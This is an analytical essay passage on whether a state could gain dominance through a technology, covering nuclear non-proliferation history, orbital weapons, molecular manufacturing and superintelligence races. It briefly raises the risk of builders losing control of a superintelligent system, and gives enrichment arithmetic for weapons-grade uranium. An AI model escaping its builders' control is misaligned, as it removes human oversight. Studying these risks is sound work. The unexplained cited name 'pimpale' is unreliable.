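In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear weapons project, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. American satellites had photographed the test site in western China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that analysts nonetheless expected the bomb to use plutonium and did not realise that a plant at Lanzhou was already making enough enriched uranium for one. A 1964 State Department study argued that an attack would only delay the Chinese and that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much. That September President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China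 test a bomb than attack it unprovoked and alone. The United States then had tens of thousands of warheads and China had none, so American restraint had little to do with fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation.

In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1994 President Clinton's defense department prepared to bomb the complex. North Korea had no usable nuclear arsenal, but its artillery could hit Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months. Clinton instead accepted an agreement that froze the reactor, and the agreement held until 2002. In 2010 the North Koreans showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, which foreign intelligence services had not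 located.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a few minutes in 1981, but scholars disagree about whether the attack helped keep Iraq from the bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had pursued a bomb hesitantly until then, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a secret enrichment project with far more people and money. Defenders of the attack answer that the reactor might have given him plutonium sooner. The coalition that attacked Iraq in 1991 knew less about its nuclear sites than Israel had in 1981. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), coalition planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq's project ended because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors with unusual powers.

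The attack on Syria was the most successful. Syria had disguised a reactor in its eastern desert with false walls and a false roof, and Israel obtained photographs of the inside in the spring of 2007. President Bush declined to bomb the reactor, partly because American intelligence had little confidence that Syria had the rest of a weapons programme. Israel destroyed it in September, before it started running. Israel kept silent about the raid, so the Syrian government could pretend that nothing important had happened, and Syria did not retaliate. But the Syrian project depended on a single building and on foreign help, and a richer country would have less reason to rely on either.

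### Iran since June 2025

Iran is a member of the treaty, and until June 2025 inspectors visited its nuclear sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They had watched it enrich uranium to 60 percent, above the 3.67 percent limit in a 2015 agreement that the United States left in 2018. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated".

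In its last estimate, for the day the bombing began, the agency put Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The 60 percent uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times the agency's figure for one bomb. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. In the standard units, making 1.75 kilograms of 60 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 219 units of work, and enriching that to one kilogram at 90 percent, the usual level for a bomb, takes only two more. A set of 170 centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could complete this last step for one bomb in about a month. Iran had many thousands of centrifuges before the attacks. The whole 60 percent stock weighs about 650 kilograms in its usual chemical form, without containers, so one truck could carry it.

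In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a wider war. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites. In June the two sides signed a preliminary agreement to end the war. Grossi said that Iran's pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that he expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but that Iran would admit them only after a final agreement.

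There was no final agreement by the end of November. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. Five days later Grossi said he could not say where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

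He also doesn't know the state of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. They have never been inside or confirmed its location, though diplomats think it is in a network of tunnels, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Iran denies wanting one, and in October Grossi said there was no sign that it had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to another Asharq Al-Awsat report. The attacks have probably stopped most known enrichment for now. But inspectors no longer know how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran has or where it is, as they did before the attacks.

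The Iranian government says it cannot readmit inspectors while the threat of attack remains. In November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suggested that the agency wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of the country's nuclear organisation, said that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). These arguments may be excuses, but Iran has now been bombed twice, and they repeat the Soviet objection of 1946 that inspectors' maps would be useful to bombers.

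### How much non-proliferation has achieved

Nine states, including South Africa, acquired the bomb after the United States, which would have preferred to stop most of them. It ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, its closest wartime partner, in 1946, and Britain had its own bomb six years later. On this record, no owner has come close to dominance. A state with practically unlimited power over its rivals would not have let the Soviet Union and China build arsenals that could destroy it.

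The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that keeping the bomb from other states, friends as well as enemies, has been a main aim of American strategy since 1945, comparable to containing the Soviet Union. The United States feared that even a weak state with a few bombs could limit its freedom of action. To prevent proliferation, it used treaties, promises of protection, arms sales, sanctions, sabotage and threats, and sometimes worked with the Soviet Union.

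These methods worked best on countries that depended on American protection. In the mid-1970s the United States warned South Korea that buying a French plant for separating plutonium would endanger their alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied plutonium for bombs. Neither case required an attack, because the United States could quickly withdraw support that both governments needed.

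Non-proliferation efforts may have succeeded more often than their visible failures suggest. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that states which depend on the United States usually avoid starting a weapons programme because they expect sanctions. The states that start one anyway are those least vulnerable to sanctions, so the sanctions the United States actually imposes tend to fail.

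The difficulty of building a bomb also helped limit its spread. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), finds that serious bomb projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about seventeen and mostly failed. He blames rulers who interfered with their scientists and drove good ones away. Export controls and sabotage probably slowed the later projects too, and the causes are hard to separate. Other countries, including Sweden, gave up their plans partly because they decided they would be safer without a bomb.

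About thirty states have at some time explored building a bomb, and only ten built one. That is a great achievement for preventing nuclear war. But dominance is a much stricter standard, because the two or three most powerful rivals matter more than the other twenty-odd states, and the United States could not stop those rivals. Its willingness to stop other states also varied with its other interests. In 1969 President Nixon accepted Israel's undeclared bomb, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration tolerated Pakistan's project because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, a trade that a dominant country would not have needed to make.

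### Enforcement by a club

Much of the pressure on states seeking the bomb has come from several nuclear states acting together. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that one of its satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, several governments protested, and South Africa abandoned the test. The two superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, but their cooperation worked quickly because both wanted to stop the test and neither had to give anything up. South Africa still went on to build six bombs in secret.

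The members of such a club rarely agree so completely. When the Security Council met on Iran in October 2026, 11 of its 15 members voted to put the matter on the agenda, and Russia and China voted against. The veto does not apply to procedural votes like that one, but either country could veto new sanctions or authorisation for an attack. If each of the five permanent members had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting a given measure, all five would accept it only about a third of the time. A government under pressure therefore looks for one protector. North Korea survived decades of sanctions partly because China kept trading with it.

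A club also needs the consent of outsiders, which a dominant owner would not need. The five recognised owners offered the rest of the world peaceful technology and a promise to disarm because they could not inspect every country by force. With that consent, inspectors can enter far more places than any air force could watch, but countries become less willing to give it when the owners keep their arsenals or attack a treaty member that was under inspection. Some Iranian politicians now want their country to leave the treaty, which its terms allow.

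The largest difference is that a dominant owner could forbid any state, even the most powerful, to build a rival weapon. Members of a nuclear club can forbid only outsiders, because each of the main members could retaliate against the others. The United States and Russia together might be able to stop a small country from building a bomb, but neither could stop the other from adding a thousand more to its arsenal.

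## Space weapons, molecular manufacturing and superintelligence as candidates

During the Cold War neither superpower could stop the other from building more warheads. Some writers believe that another technology could give one state that power. This section considers three candidates, which are weapons in orbit, machines that build products atom by atom, and artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. None yet exists in a form that could do this, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about what they would do, plus some measurements of how far ahead the leading AI developers are.

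### Controlling low Earth orbit

Everett Dolman, an American political scientist, proposed in *Astropolitik* (2002) that the United States seize military control of low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground. He adapted the geographer Halford Mackinder's argument, made a century earlier, that whoever ruled the interior of Eurasia could command the world. Dolman thought low orbit was similarly important because spacecraft have to pass through it and getting there is the hardest part of the journey. A rocket leaving the Earth for good needs about three-quarters of its total change in speed to reach low orbit. A state that already had weapons there could shoot at other states' rockets on their way up.

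Under Dolman's plan, the United States would first withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to claim territory in space or put nuclear weapons in orbit. It would then station weapons in low orbit and destroy military spacecraft that other states tried to put there. Dolman wanted the United States to keep space open to peaceful trade, and he thought a liberal democracy could be trusted with this much power.

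The plan would be easy to enforce in one respect, because a rival could hardly build up a force in orbit secretly. Rocket launches are bright, and large rockets leave from a few dozen known sites. But controlling orbit gives a state only limited power over the ground. A ten-ton metal rod dropped from orbit and striking at 3 kilometres a second would carry about 4.5 megajoules per kilogram, slightly more than TNT, so it would do roughly as much damage as 11 tons of explosive. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would take about 1,400 rods. To be safe from a nuclear rival, the state would also have to stop missiles as they rose through space, which would require enormous constellations of interceptors.

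Satellites are also easy to destroy from the ground. In January 2007 China hit one of its own old weather satellites with a missile and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the lingering radiation disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A state shut out of orbit could use either method to ruin orbit for the state that controlled it, and would lose little by doing so.

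The political scientist Daniel Deudney criticises military expansion into space in *Dark Skies* (2020). He counts long-range missiles as space weapons, because they travel through space, and argues that military activity there has already made nuclear war more dangerous. He also fears that a state that controlled orbit would be close to a world government, with no foreign power and perhaps no domestic institution able to restrain it. Dolman relies on the character of the United States to prevent abuse, whereas Deudney wants states to restrain one another through arms control. They disagree mainly about whether such dominance would be good, so the vulnerability of satellites is a stronger reason than Deudney's criticism to doubt that it is possible.

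Deudney also warns that a state able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one toward it. The asteroid might take years to arrive and could also ruin the state that sent it, so it would be of little use for governing.

The United States has never tried Dolman's plan. By 2025 one American company, SpaceX, operated more than half of the world's working satellites, but China had completed its own space station in 2022 without interference. To prevent China from building the station, the United States would have had to shoot down a nuclear power's rockets.

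### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is a hypothetical technology for building products by placing individual atoms or molecules where a design calls for them. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which describes "assemblers", programmable machines smaller than a living cell that could build a huge range of things, including copies of themselves.

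Assemblers would have to copy themselves because atoms are so small. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, but a machine that placed one atom a second would need more than a million billion years to make a gram of carbon. If an assembler can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, turning one assembler into about 69 billion.

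Drexler argued that the first state to develop assemblers could quickly build a decisive military force. He thought it could use tiny machines and AI to infiltrate, seize and govern territory, whereas a bomb can only destroy. If so, a state with assemblers could fit the punishment to the offence, which it cannot do with nuclear weapons. Drexler did not think his own country should give up the research, because others would continue it.

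Some chemists doubt that assemblers can work. In a published 2003 exchange, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the working space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells build molecules without them. A 2006 US National Research Council review concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurately such systems might work. pimpale still gives nanotechnology as an example of a weapon that needs fundamental breakthroughs.

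If assemblers work, even a short lead might be valuable. Suppose two states can each double their arsenals every week and one starts ten weeks earlier. As long as both keep doubling, the leader has about 1,000 times as many weapons (2^10). Once the leader runs short of metal, energy or space, its rival needs only ten more weeks to match it. The leader therefore has a strong reason to use its advantage before then.

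In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, the physicist Mark Gubrud expects molecular manufacturing to make the world less stable than nuclear weapons did. States that can already destroy each other gain little from more warheads, but two states with assemblers could each multiply their forces quickly, so each would fear starting second. Once the new forces met at sea and in space, striking first would bring a further advantage. Gubrud dismisses more colourful ideas, such as a germ that kills only people with certain genes, because it would endanger its makers and do nothing to an enemy whose weapons could run without people.

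Gubrud nevertheless thinks it unlikely that any country will gain a decisive lead, partly because an early lead is expensive. If the cost of developing assemblers halved every two years as the related science advanced, having them six years early would cost eight times as much, and countries that couldn't afford this would not be far behind. He expects a country that did gain the lead to have at most a few years to decide whether to impose its will. Nuclear weapons would still deter it until its machines were very refined, and he doubts that democratic politicians would start a war even against a large rival that had lost its nuclear weapons.

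The doubt about politicians is probably the weakest of these arguments, since politicians might feel differently about machines that could disarm a country with few deaths. The argument about nuclear deterrence is harder to answer, because a thousandfold advantage in drones or tanks would not protect a country's cities unless the new machines could also find and disable its rival's missiles.

### How superintelligence could turn a lead into dominance

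*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper describes it as more than a new weapon, because its owner could use it to speed up all later military research. If assemblers or a reliable missile defence are possible, a superintelligent system might develop them decades before people would.

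The case for superintelligence as a dominant technology starts with one developer holding a small lead. That developer uses its AI to do AI research, which produces better AI, which then does the research faster. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. The developer, or a government that takes over the project, then puts many copies of the system to work designing weapons and running factories. Rivals fall further behind every month, until the system's owner can disarm them or forbid them to continue.

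Faster research makes any given lead worth more. If AI speeds up research twentyfold, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, which is longer than the United States had the bomb to itself. But construction and physical experiments would probably speed up much less, so the leading developer might have far better designs than its rivals and still need years to build the weapons.

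Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the strongest conclusion from this reasoning in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that claim for the sake of argument and find that it has two requirements. Military power has to improve extremely rapidly, because other states can keep up with gradual improvement through projects of their own. The improvement also has to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a rival that can still destroy the cities of the state that has superintelligence does not have to obey it.

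Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state might gain subnuclear dominance from a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's power and water systems, or from a new generation of drones. It could then defeat many opponents, but nuclear powers could still retaliate. A state with a strategic monopoly could prevent that retaliation too, for instance by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by intercepting every missile. Only a technology that gave its owner a strategic monopoly would be dominant in the sense used here. They compare such an owner with the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though Cortés was also helped by tens of thousands of local allies and an epidemic.

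It is uncertain whether the improvement would be fast enough. pimpale argues that when Bostrom and others developed these ideas, they could imagine AI that rewrote its own program and went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks. Today's systems need long training runs on many chips, so pimpale expects the same change to take months or years. Several projects would probably go through it at the same time, with none far ahead.

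### How far ahead the leading AI developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each language model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then no model has led for much more than three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

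| Comparison | Period | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over every other model | From March 2023 | About a year |
| Each later top model over the next | February 2024 to June 2026 | Median of about seven weeks |
| Best closed models over the best open ones, which anyone can download | Since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Best American models over the best Chinese ones | Since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |

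The last two rows also come from Epoch AI. More recent scores suggest that China's lag has stayed about the same. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, almost exactly what Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on its release six months earlier.

These leads are far shorter than the 49 months of the nuclear monopoly. But if research were twenty times faster, seven weeks would bring as much progress as about two years and eight months at the old pace. Whether such short leads rule out dominance depends on how much AI speeds up research and whether the leader gets that speedup before everyone else.

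The index can also make leads look shorter than they are, because it counts a change whenever a new model takes first place, even if the same company made the old one. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its GPT-5.4 Pro. All the models that have held first place since 2023 are American, so an American government that took control of its companies' work would lead China by months rather than weeks.

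Developers may also have better models than they sell. Selected partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before Anthropic released it to the public, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. These flaws endangered anyone who did not know about them, so a government that kept such a model to itself for a few months could have gained a far greater advantage than a ranking of public models would indicate. Competitors would also have less to copy from a secret project.

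Other features of the index make small gaps unreliable. ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro 161 to 160. In a later version of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads 161.3 to 161.0, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Epoch recalculates all the scores together when it adds results, so old scores can change. It also warns that developers may report only the tests on which their models do well, and it runs its own tests to try to correct for this.

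A strategic lead in AI depends on more than models' test scores. A country is stronger than another with equally good models if it has ten times as many chips to run them on, or if only it has connected them to its factories and armed forces.

### Copying the model and building the weapons

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be decisive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans in every cognitive field. They suggest that people who favour a race imagine that some level of capability gives power over everyone at the level below. But progress may be continuous, so that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A state would then need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and would have to keep it while they tried to catch up.

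Rivals can close the gap by training their own models on the answers that a leading model gives to paying customers, or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-equipped state. Unlike a stolen bomb design, a stolen model can be used with only chips and competent staff. But a thief with a tenth of the owner's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, and will do research more slowly from then on.

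Weapons are another obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and note that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly. Even a brilliant design needs factories to produce it, as the American shortage of bombs before 1949 showed. A weapon that has never been used in war may also fail when it is first used in one.

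These arguments are strongest against a quick victory. A system better than any engineer could presumably design better robots and factories, and if those factories could build more factories, production would grow as Drexler imagined for assemblers. Nobody knows how long the first few doublings would take. The owner also could not hide the buildup, because other countries' satellites would detect the spread of automated factories, and those countries would be alarmed. Cyberweapons avoid this problem because they need almost no manufacturing, but a cyberattack alone probably could not disarm a nuclear power whose submarines can fire on orders given in advance.

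### Sabotage by rivals

A rival that cannot catch up may try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect nuclear-armed states to treat a bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival and to sabotage it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could start by secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. They think AI projects are already so easy to sabotage that this deterrence exists by default.

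To keep it stable, they recommend that states say clearly how they would respond to each step, let rivals see some of what happens in their data centres, and build the centres far from cities. Distance from cities would save lives in an attack and make the threat of one easier to believe.

Past sabotage has mostly caused delays. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010, roughly a tenth of the total, and Iran replaced them within months. A delay of a few months made little difference to a decades-old project, but it would erase a seven-week lead, so similar sabotage could matter much more in a close AI race. The leader can also sabotage its rivals.

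The main difficulty for rivals is knowing when to attack. Data centres large enough to train the best models are hard to hide, but they look the same from outside whether the owner is training a chatbot or a model that designs weapons. Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. If progress is gradual, each new model will be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single one will seem to justify a war. If progress is sudden, the owner may be able to protect itself before rivals recognise the danger.

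Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would also be extremely risky for the attacker. Katzke and Futerman think that a frightened government might do it anyway, hoping that the other country would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Their reasoning resembles the earlier case for preventive war, in which a government that expects to lose everything later would rather fight than wait. The possibility of an attack can deter the leading country even if the attack is not certain, just as the possibility of retaliation can deter a first strike.

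### Whether a race would defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race look necessary also make it extremely dangerous, even for the winner. If superintelligence would overwhelm any army, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that strong could also overwhelm the country that built it if the builders lost control. If they kept control, the small group in charge would have unprecedented power over the country's citizens. To win, a state would have to survive all three dangers, and an independent 80 percent chance of surviving each would give it about a 51 percent chance overall.

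A sudden jump in capability makes the technology decisive because rivals have no time to respond. It also raises the danger of losing control, since the builders have no time to test what they have built. Slower improvement would be easier to supervise, but rivals could match it more easily.

Whether a government should therefore hold back depends on how it ranks the outcomes. Advocates of racing usually assume something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a "trust dilemma", in which each side most prefers that neither race, and races only because it expects the other to. The table gives invented values for one side under each view.

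| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 4 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always scores one point more. In the trust dilemma, if q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is better when

4q > 3q + (1 − q)

which is true when q is above 50 percent. The two columns differ only in whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks that the winner of a race would be safe will choose the first column, and someone persuaded by the three dangers will choose the second.

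Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the first set of values to show how their objections make a race less attractive. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better choice for each side individually. They are unsure what a state should do if it knew its opponent would race, and rely more on the claim that states can influence each other's decisions.

Even in the trust dilemma, each side has to be able to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful, since companies already train their commercial models on enormous numbers of the most advanced chips. In 1946, by contrast, negotiators could at least agree that a country with no reactors had no bomb project.

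### An economy a hundred times larger

A leader might also become dominant by growing much richer than everyone else. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies and tracks how far one is ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses it, and in the hardware to run it. Leaving out hardware, the core of the model is

change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

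change in use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

Here a and d are the rates at which each gap would grow by itself, and they are negative if rivals tend to catch up. The other two terms link the gaps: b measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and c measures how much improving AI increases its use. A lead grows if a is positive, which corresponds to an intelligence explosion. It can also grow when a and d are both negative, if b × c is larger than a × d. With a and d at −0.2 and b and c at 0.9, b × c is 0.81 and a × d is 0.04, so the lead grows even though each gap would shrink by itself. With a and d at −0.25, b at 0.05 and c at 0.1, the lead disappears.

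Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. In 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income grew to more than 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The two converged in about a fifth of the runs.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, mostly for values that nobody has measured for AGI, so they are not probabilities. The breakdown is more informative. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included self-reinforcing improvement in AI. The other 82 did not, and in 80 of those the leader kept reinvesting its extra income in hardware. A modest lead can therefore become overwhelming without an intelligence explosion, but in this model it rarely does so within 20 years.

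The follower is also less likely to stop the process if self-reinforcing improvement drives it. Sytsma tested policies that started once the leader was five times richer. The strongest combined tight controls on chips with other measures to slow the leader's research and construction. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without self-reinforcing improvement, but in only 12 percent of runs with it. Weaker measures often worked better if they began earlier. In the runs with self-reinforcing improvement, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, though *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short article on the same research, mentions some that took only three.

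A much larger economy does not by itself let a state command others, as Sytsma says. The United States has an economy roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but it could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons and has not been able to take them away. The Washington research group CNAS (2026) likewise argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence.

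Wealth would help the owner afford everything else dominance requires. In Sytsma's example, a leader has a hundred times its rival's income and invests a tenth of it in hardware, so it spends ten times the rival's entire output every year. It could probably afford the sensors, interceptors and factories that no country can afford now. But its rivals would have years to watch the gap grow, and those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them before the new defences were ready.

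### The candidates against the six conditions

In the table, "argued" means there is a reasonable case that the candidate would meet the condition and no equally strong objection. "Disputed" means both sides have serious arguments, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Condition | Control of low orbit | Molecular manufacturing | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disarms or compels rivals | Disputed: it could block launches, but orbital weapons add little force on the ground | Argued, if assemblers are possible: machines could seize and hold territory as well as destroy | Argued, if it leads to new weapons; greater wealth alone would not be enough |
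| No defence or retaliation answers it | Disputed: missiles from the ground can destroy satellites, and nuclear arsenals remain | Disputed: nuclear weapons would deter the owner until the machines were very advanced | Disputed: it would have to find or intercept nearly every nuclear weapon |
| Rivals cannot hide | Argued for rocket launches, but not for submarines or laboratories | Unknown: assemblers might search well, but a rival's assemblers might also be easy to hide | Disputed: AI helps both search and deception, and data centres are easier to find than algorithms |
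| Rivals cannot infiltrate or catch up in time | Disputed: other states already launch rockets and can attack satellites | Disputed: a lead of weeks might be enough, but rivals could catch up just as quickly | Disputed: current leads are short and theft is easy, but faster research could widen a lead |
| The owner will use it, and rivals believe it | Disputed: the United States has not tried | Unknown: Gubrud doubts that democracies would attack | Unknown: it depends on who controls the system, and on whether anyone does |
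| The owner can keep enforcing | Disputed: launches are easy to see, but debris could make the orbit useless | Unknown: the owner would have to stop every secret attempt to build an assembler | Disputed: AI could watch everyone, but the owner might lose control of it |
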